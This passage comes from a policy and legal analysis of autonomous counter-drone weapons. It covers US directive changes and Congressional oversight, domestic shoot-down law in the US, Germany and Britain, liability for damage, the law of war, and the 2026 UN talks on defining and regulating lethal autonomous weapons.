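Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would protect American troops from friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after such an incident, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Friendly fire in an ally's airspace was a plausible concern after the losses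 over Kuwait in March 2026.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the drafters had made the current version adaptable to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself.

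Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for autonomous warfare is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Under the schedule in the June memorandum, the directive should have had at least one annual review by then.

### What Congress has done

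Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires each notice to give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The duty also applies to any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon can't end the requirement by issuing a new version.

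Congress will learn little about automatic counter-drone defences from the notices. A weapon that qualifies for an exemption needs no waiver, and most defences of bases and vehicles are likely to qualify. Section 1061 would not require a notice if a base installed an automatic net under the exemption.

A Senate bill would go further. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would turn the existing review process into law and require systems to:

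- allow an operator to supervise them, and to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

None of this would require a person to approve each shot. The draft also urges the department to make full use of autonomous weapons. The requirement for manual control would be hard to apply to a vehicle protection system that reacts in less than a millisecond, because the crew could only switch it off before or after an attack.

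The most useful provision for counter-drone work may be a repository of incidents, which would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. There is no error rate today, and calculating one would also require the number of engagements and the number of friendly aircraft nearby.

The draft also relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. A committee draft has no legal force, and negotiators often change or remove its provisions before a defence act becomes law.

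### Hegseth's memo on delay

While Congress considered new checks, Hegseth was trying to speed up the existing ones. In a memo of 28 September 2026, he told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, and called for a single department-wide process to cut the approval time for tested software from months to days or weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

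Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, directs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) quotes Hegseth's promise that self-imposed restrictions will not delay protection against drones.

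The memo deals with buying and fielding weapons. Nothing in Vincent's two reports suggests that the memo lets a weapon fire without a person or suspends Directive 3000.09. But the directive's senior review is a restriction the Pentagon imposed on itself, so officials may feel pressure to find that a weapon is exempt.

It is sensible to record the risk of delay, because an interceptor that sits in a warehouse can't stop a drone. But an official who refuses a request must now report that risk, while the reports describe no matching entry for one who approves a weapon too early. Safety reviewers would have a fairer incentive if the same form listed both risks. The Senate's proposed repository would supply part of the missing information about early approval, but only after something had gone wrong.

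### Who may bring down a drone in American airspace

The law of war allows soldiers to shoot at enemy drones. In peacetime, US law treats a drone as an aircraft, and wilfully destroying one can lead to up to 20 years in prison under section 32 of title 18 of the US Code, which also protects airliners. A farmer who shoots down a neighbour's camera drone could therefore face prison as well as having to pay for the drone.

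Congress has made exceptions for particular agencies. Section 130i of title 10 lets the Defense Department protect certain facilities and assets in the United States, such as those linked to nuclear deterrence or missile defence. Its personnel may track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt its controls, seize it or use reasonable force to destroy it. Section 124n of title 6 gives similar powers to the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, extending similar powers to state and local police who have completed federal training.

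The January 2026 guidance let base commanders decide locally how to use the military's power, within limits set from above, but it did not authorise automatic fire.

DefenseScoop reported that federal agencies agreed in November 2026 on a memorandum of understanding to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety. The two laser incidents near El Paso are a good reason for such an agreement, but an agreement between headquarters helps only if flight plans reach the person operating the weapon.

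These American statutes do not mention automatic engagement. They authorise named departments and their personnel to act, and allow reasonable force "if necessary". A commander who switches on an automatic net would probably have to argue that the force was reasonable for every drone that met the preset limits, including a hobbyist's drone that had strayed into the area. That argument is plausible for a closed missile site at night but weak for a stadium car park, where a person could look at the drone first.

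### Germany and the United Kingdom

German law faces a constitutional problem that American law does not. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a power in the Aviation Security Act of 2005 that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would violate the passengers' human dignity. That objection does not apply to a drone with no one on board. But the court also ruled on how far the constitution lets the armed forces use military weapons inside Germany, and protecting the public from drones remains mainly a police task.

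In autumn 2025 the German cabinet approved bills to give the federal police explicit powers to counter drones, including by shooting them down, and to let the armed forces use weapons against drones when supporting the police. Germany's general rules on police force require officers to choose the mildest means that will work and to keep the harm in proportion to the danger. Both requirements would also apply to a net launched by software.

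Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated official decision only if another law allows it and the decision involves no discretion. The section may not apply directly to catching a drone, which is a physical act rather than a formal decision. But it suggests that lawmakers would need to authorise automatic interception clearly, because deciding whether to stop a drone involves much discretion. The police may therefore be able to use an interceptor from the SPRIND competition only with a person in charge, even though the competition was for a system that works without human intervention.

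In the United Kingdom, destroying someone else's drone is normally criminal damage. Section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows a person to use reasonable force to prevent a crime, which can justify bringing down a drone that is delivering a weapon to a prison. A 2021 act on unmanned aircraft lets police officers order a pilot to land, but this helps only if they can find the pilot, and it does little against a drone on a preprogrammed route.

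John Healey, as defence secretary, announced in October 2025 that the government would give military personnel a specific power to shoot down drones that threatened British bases, so that they would not have to rely on the general law of reasonable force. British law, like German and American law, has no general provision that lets a machine decide to shoot down a drone in peacetime. Under the Criminal Law Act 1967, the person who switched on an automatic weapon would have to show that its use was reasonable in circumstances that arose after they had left the controls.

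### Who pays for the damage

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That settles whom the military might discipline, but not who pays for the damage when a netted drone falls through a windscreen.

In the United States, the injured driver could sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes it liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer would be. But the act excludes claims that arise from discretionary policy decisions, combat in wartime or events in a foreign country. A court might treat a commander's choice of how wide to draw the engagement zone as discretionary, but a technician's failure to load the flight list as ordinary negligence. The outcome could depend on which of the two caused the capture.

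American soldiers injured by their own side's automatic weapon usually could not sue the government. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries connected with their service. They receive military benefits instead.

They could try suing the manufacturer, but another Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), protects a contractor that followed reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is hard to say how a court would apply that to a classifier, because the government may specify that the software should recognise 99 per cent of hostile drones without specifying how, or which friendly drones it will mistake for hostile ones.

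German law generally shifts liability for an official's breach of duty from the official to the state, so an officer who wrongly activates a net would seldom have to pay the victim personally. A drone's operator is liable for damage the drone causes to people and property on the ground, even if the operator was not at fault. After a justified interception, the operator may therefore have to pay at least part of the cost.

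Under section 76 of Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982, the owner of an aircraft is liable for damage caused by anything that falls from it, without proof of negligence. If an automatic net wrongly caught a hobbyist's drone and a piece of it broke someone's greenhouse, the greenhouse owner could claim from the hobbyist. The hobbyist could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible for the net, but would need to show that this person was legally at fault, which could be difficult if the system keeps no record of why it chose that drone.

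## The law of war and the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

In wartime, a country that lets a weapon fire by itself must follow the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, as well as its own regulations. This law has no special rules for automatic interception, so the general rules on attacks apply. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians.

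Under the law of war, shooting down an incoming drone counts as an attack, even when the crew is defending itself. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on attacks, defines them as acts of violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, therefore says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that every strike by an automatic weapon has to comply with those rules. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards its main rules as customary law that binds every country.

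### Distinction when the target is a drone

The law of war is easier to follow when an automatic weapon targets drones rather than people. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or falling wounded, which a drone can't do. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, which a sensor might mistake for preparing to shoot. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but only to restrict those that target objects.

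A Shahed is also a weapon for its whole flight, which makes it a military objective by nature under the law of war. The ICRC includes enemy weapons, military radars, tanks and warships in this category. Other objects are military only because of their location or use, such as a hotel that houses troops, and they become civilian again when that use ends. An automatic weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description, so it is safest when everything that fits the description is military all the time.

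Small quadcopters are hard to classify under this scheme. A DJI Mavic is a civilian product that becomes a military objective when a soldier flies it over enemy trenches, but on radar and on camera it looks the same as a journalist's Mavic, which is not a military objective. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. There may be little doubt near a front line where the army has banned civilian flying, but there is plenty in a town where an electricity company inspects its cables by drone. Using the same classifier could therefore be lawful near the front line and unlawful in the town.

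Among crewed aircraft, an enemy fighter jet is a lawful target, while an airliner or a medical helicopter is not. A defence that reliably engages only drones never has to tell them apart. The rule of distinction protects civilians and enemies who are out of the fight, but not the defender's own aircraft. A commander can therefore comply with it fully and still have a weapon that is dangerous to friendly pilots. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three allied airmen, probably without breaking this rule.

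The ICRC's main demand is that commanders make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active, because nobody picks the individual target. At the base that permitted automatic interception from ten in the evening until five in the morning, the commander would have to account for anything that might enter the area during those seven hours. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to switch on a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it, so a commander could break the law even if the weapon destroyed only enemy drones.

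Lawyers disagree about when the commander must verify the target. The ICRC holds that an automatic attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the legal assessment must come before that. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack. On that reading, the commander can't complete the check before activation, because nobody knows yet which object the weapon will attack.

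Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and choosing which object to attack. With an automatic gun, a person could decide in advance that a Shahed flying towards the base is a lawful target, but the software would still have to establish that a particular track is a Shahed. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since the ICRC also recognises a continuing duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If Sari is right, though, a radar fault during operation is a legal problem as well as a technical one, even if the planning was careful.

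### Debris over a town

A drone that a defender stops in flight will fall, possibly with its warhead intact. Proportionality requires the commander to consider all reasonably foreseeable civilian harm, and the ICRC includes indirect effects. On that view, if falling debris is likely to cut the power to a hospital, the commander must also consider the harm to its patients.

The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so software can't calculate whether a particular shot is proportionate. A person can decide part of this in advance, for example by marking on a map where a gun may not fire. Suppose a Shahed flying at 56 metres per second has to cross 10 kilometres of farmland and then a town 3 kilometres wide to reach an ammunition depot. It spends about three minutes over the fields and less than one over the houses. A defender who can intercept it over the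 fields should do so, and may have to hold fire over the town if the depot is nearly empty. When an FPV drone dives at a vehicle in a street, the defender can't choose to intercept it somewhere safer.

When the drone is aimed at the town itself, letting it through would usually kill more people than shooting it down. But the rule weighs civilian harm against *military* advantage, and saving residents is not obviously a military advantage. Read literally, the rule could make it harder to justify defending homes than defending a depot. It makes more sense to count destroying an armed enemy drone as a military advantage wherever the drone is heading.

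In a raid, the commander may also want to judge all the interceptions together. The ICRC accepts this only for strikes within one finite operation. Twenty shots at one incoming formation might qualify, but all the shots a weapon fires during a seven-hour permission to fire would not.

### Precaution and the seconds available

"Feasible" in the rule on precautions means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. The ICRC rejects the argument that checking targets wasn't feasible because a weapon reacts too fast for anyone to intervene, if a slower weapon could have done the job. The law may require an army to use the slower weapon if it would have let a person intervene and reduce the danger to civilians.

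The time available to decide therefore affects which precautions the law requires. When the radar detected a drone 1,500 metres from the parked command vehicle, the operator had time to look at a picture, and the duty of precaution probably requires someone to look if civilian aircraft might be nearby. A rocket fired at a tank from 60 metres away leaves no time for a person to check, whichever weapon the defence uses, so the crew have to take precautions earlier, for instance by keeping civilians and their own infantry away from the vehicle.

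The raid of 20 drones is harder to judge, because one operator could not check every target in time but ten could have. The crew on duty can fairly say that more checks were not possible. The officer who assigned only one person to the console has a weaker excuse, at least if other trained operators were available.

Precaution also affects the choice of weapon. The ICRC says commanders may have to choose an automatic weapon that a person can quickly switch off over one without that option. Similar reasoning favours a net with a parachute rather than a machine gun above a street, if the net stops nearly as many drones. If it stops far fewer, the people below may be safer with the gun.

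### How the UN definition changed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement without settling whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft as the talks went on.

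The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the notes below the definition, a system could still meet it even if a person had set the target's parameters, or even if someone could use the system without killing anyone. Another note left room to exclude certain types of system later.

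Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair had just restored "identify" beside "select and engage" and replaced "user" with "operator". Restoring "identify" may matter for counter-drone defence. If a system must perform all three tasks to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, a system whose operator labels each drone as hostile might not meet it, even if the software then chooses which drones to shoot and when. Sari thinks negotiators have put too much weight on how the verbs are joined, and would look instead at how the person and the machine divide the work.

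The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, made smaller changes. It applied "functionally integrated" to the components instead of the whole combination, and changed the description of the person who did not intervene to "a human operating the system". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July and a revised one of 3 September. In these drafts the definition was paragraph 25.

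By the last session, which began on 31 August, the note on human-set parameters had a second sentence excluding systems whose operators had chosen the targets. Germany's delegate mentioned fire-and-forget weapons as one concern. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate called the sentence a loophole because an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

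Delegates also discussed where to place the word "specific". The chair proposed to exclude systems that attack a "specific group of targets". Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh joined the ICRC in preferring "group of specific targets". If a commander orders interceptors to destroy the formation of 20 drones approaching from the east, that formation is a specific group. Under the alternative wording, as Bangladesh's delegate explained it, a person would also have to determine the individual targets within it.

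The chair kept his word order and put an explanation on record on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a class of targets and it works out which objects to engage, the system stays within the definition. The US directive makes much the same distinction between a flight of aircraft and a type of aircraft.

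The chair added that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. A gun built for defence can therefore still meet the definition.

The group adopted its report that night. The official date is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chair had suggested stopping the clock so delegates could finish.

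### What the negotiators cut

The definition changed less than the rules that went with it. The December text would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". It also called for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of engagements. By July the restriction to military objects was gone. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to restore a stricter version that would allow only military objectives by nature as targets.

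On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that Austria's delegate later described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. The reason given in the United Nations transcript is that some delegations objected to the treaty-like word "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States then insisted on further changes. The final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

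The loss of the word "reliability" matters for interceptors because manufacturers seldom publish how often these weapons miss or attack the wrong object. The final report still states that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law. In March the US delegation had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

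### Does the definition cover guns and nets?

The definition covers a Phalanx in automatic mode, even though an operator can override it, because the system can complete an engagement without the operator. The ICRC, whose own definition is similar, lists close-in guns and vehicle protection systems among the autonomous weapons already in use. The definition alone would not ban Phalanx, which would only have to meet whatever rules an agreement set for lawful systems.

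The first difficulty is whether a net counts as "lethal". South Korea's delegate proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence, which might have excluded nets. Panama's delegate objected that the law of war protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage, and doesn't use lethality as a test. The chair had wanted to preserve the existing compromise, and the note about non-lethal use stayed in. He read the text as covering any system with the listed abilities, even if a particular use kills nobody.

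The other difficulty is that the system must include a weapon, and the December text doesn't define "weapon". A net stops a drone by physical force, so calling it a weapon seems reasonable, but a government could argue that it is a capture tool, much like a fence. The US directive avoids this problem because it also covers non-lethal force.

| System | Within the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
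| Phalanx or Trophy | Yes | Each can select and engage targets by itself |
| Sky Sentinel turret whose users approve every shot | Probably | It can reportedly fire without approval |
| Turret that cannot fire until someone presses a button | No | A person intervenes in every engagement |
| Net interceptor that can chase only the drone its operator picked | No | A person chose the target |
| Net interceptor that attacks any drone in a zone | Probably | It chooses the target, but a net may not count as a weapon |
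| Net over a road | No | It doesn't identify or select anything |

The convention applies to armed conflict, so it does not cover a police interceptor at an airport in peacetime. Even a strong treaty under it might not affect the German competition for a fully automatic drone catcher.

### Two more years of talks

Support for a binding treaty grew during 2026. According to Varella, the number of states backing negotiations on the chair's text rose from more than 40 before the March session to more than 70 by its end. By August, the supporters included 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporting states in September, of which 70 were parties. Those 70 make up 55 per cent of the parties, which is enough to win a vote but not to produce consensus.

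Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching them, but the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without meeting it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years but did not commit to making it binding.

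The conference president, Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expects the next stage to work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones governments may regulate instead, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The old mandate asked only for elements of an instrument. The decision gives delegates an instrument to work on, but it could be either a political declaration or a treaty.

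Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia also argued these weapons could reduce harm in war. Neither China nor Britain asked for a binding treaty at the meeting. China supported developing rules for new technologies and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, while Britain wanted one that built on the report and kept broad support.

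The United States has long favoured talks in this forum, and in its 2024 submission to the UN it encouraged other countries to take part. A country can support the Geneva talks and still oppose a treaty, because each party has a veto there.

Türkiye was more explicit than any of these powers about defensive weapons. It joined the September consensus on the understanding that a system may act by itself within limits a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection". It also stated that the text does not require constant direct human control and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

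Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the March session, called for governments to negotiate the draft text into a binding instrument. It singled out the section on legal reviews, realistic testing and operator training. The draft said states "should" take these measures in addition to their legal obligations, and the coalition wanted that last phrase deleted. The change could make realistic testing of an automatic interceptor a legal duty rather than good practice.

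### Should defensive systems get easier rules?

The definition makes no exception for defence, but negotiators can still write one into the rules. The best argument for doing so is that an anti-drone weapon attacks machines with nobody on board, and a mistake usually destroys another machine. Many of these weapons also protect a fixed place or a single vehicle and finish an engagement in seconds. Under a rule requiring human approval, a rocket a third of a second from a tank would hit before anyone could approve the interception. The US exemption for local defence rests partly on similar reasoning.

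Existing practice also lends some support. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. Decades of naval experience with Phalanx show that commanders can keep an automatic weapon within narrow limits.

Limiting a weapon to drones helps only if its classifier identifies them correctly. If it mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone, the weapon can harm people it was never meant to attack. This risk is a good reason to require minimum speeds, flight lists and tests against light aircraft, but a weaker reason to require human approval of every shot, because people approved most of the mistaken shootdowns described earlier.

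The claim about bounded space applies to some weapons much better than to others. An interceptor with a radius of 20 kilometres covers about 1,260 square kilometres, nearly 180 times the area covered by a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres, and its commander has to consider all the civilian traffic in that area. A rule written for Phalanx would be far too loose for a patrolling interceptor.

The phrase "short duration" can also mislead. Trophy stops a rocket in a fraction of a second, but a crew may leave it switched on all day. The legally relevant period is the time during which the weapon could attack something, so a treaty that limited only the length of each engagement would leave most of the risk unregulated.

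There is a sound argument for automating the decision to fire when a human operator would have too little time to make it. For the interceptor beside the command vehicle, automation made a difference only within a narrow band of detection ranges. This supports allowing an automatic mode in such cases and during large raids, but not permanent permission for a type of weapon.

Armies could also reuse the software. An interceptor that finds a Shahed by camera and steers into it already has much of what it would need to find a truck. An army would have to retrain the classifier and might have to adapt the guidance for ground targets, but it could keep the same airframe, explosive and autopilot. A vehicle protection system is much harder to turn into an attack weapon because its charges reach tens of metres at most. Any more lenient rule should therefore depend partly on range, and a change of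 target class should trigger a new legal review. The ICRC already considers a new review obligatory when a modification changes how a weapon works.

Governments can also call almost anything defensive. An interceptor that destroys aircraft 40 kilometres inside another country may be protecting troops who have invaded it, and a loitering weapon that attacks radars may be protecting bombers. A rule that exempted "defensive" weapons would leave each army to classify its own, which is a good reason to base any exception on measurable limits.

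The ICRC's proposals would allow autonomous weapons to target objects that are military objectives by nature, provided that the weapons' use is limited in area, duration and scale and a supervisor can intervene in time. Phalanx on a warship at sea could meet these conditions without much change. A net that catches any small quadcopter near a base might not, because many quadcopters become military objectives only through their use.

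The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That limit would work for a ship or an empty stretch of front, but it would rule out a turret that fires by itself to protect a city from Shaheds. The turret's bullets and the debris could hit the residents it protects, but a strict ban would leave them exposed whenever a raid was too large for human operators. A treaty could instead allow automatic fire over populated areas only during a raid in progress, only at targets such as Shaheds, and only with ammunition that doesn't come down as whole bullets. Ukraine and other countries under regular attack would probably reject a treaty that allowed much less.
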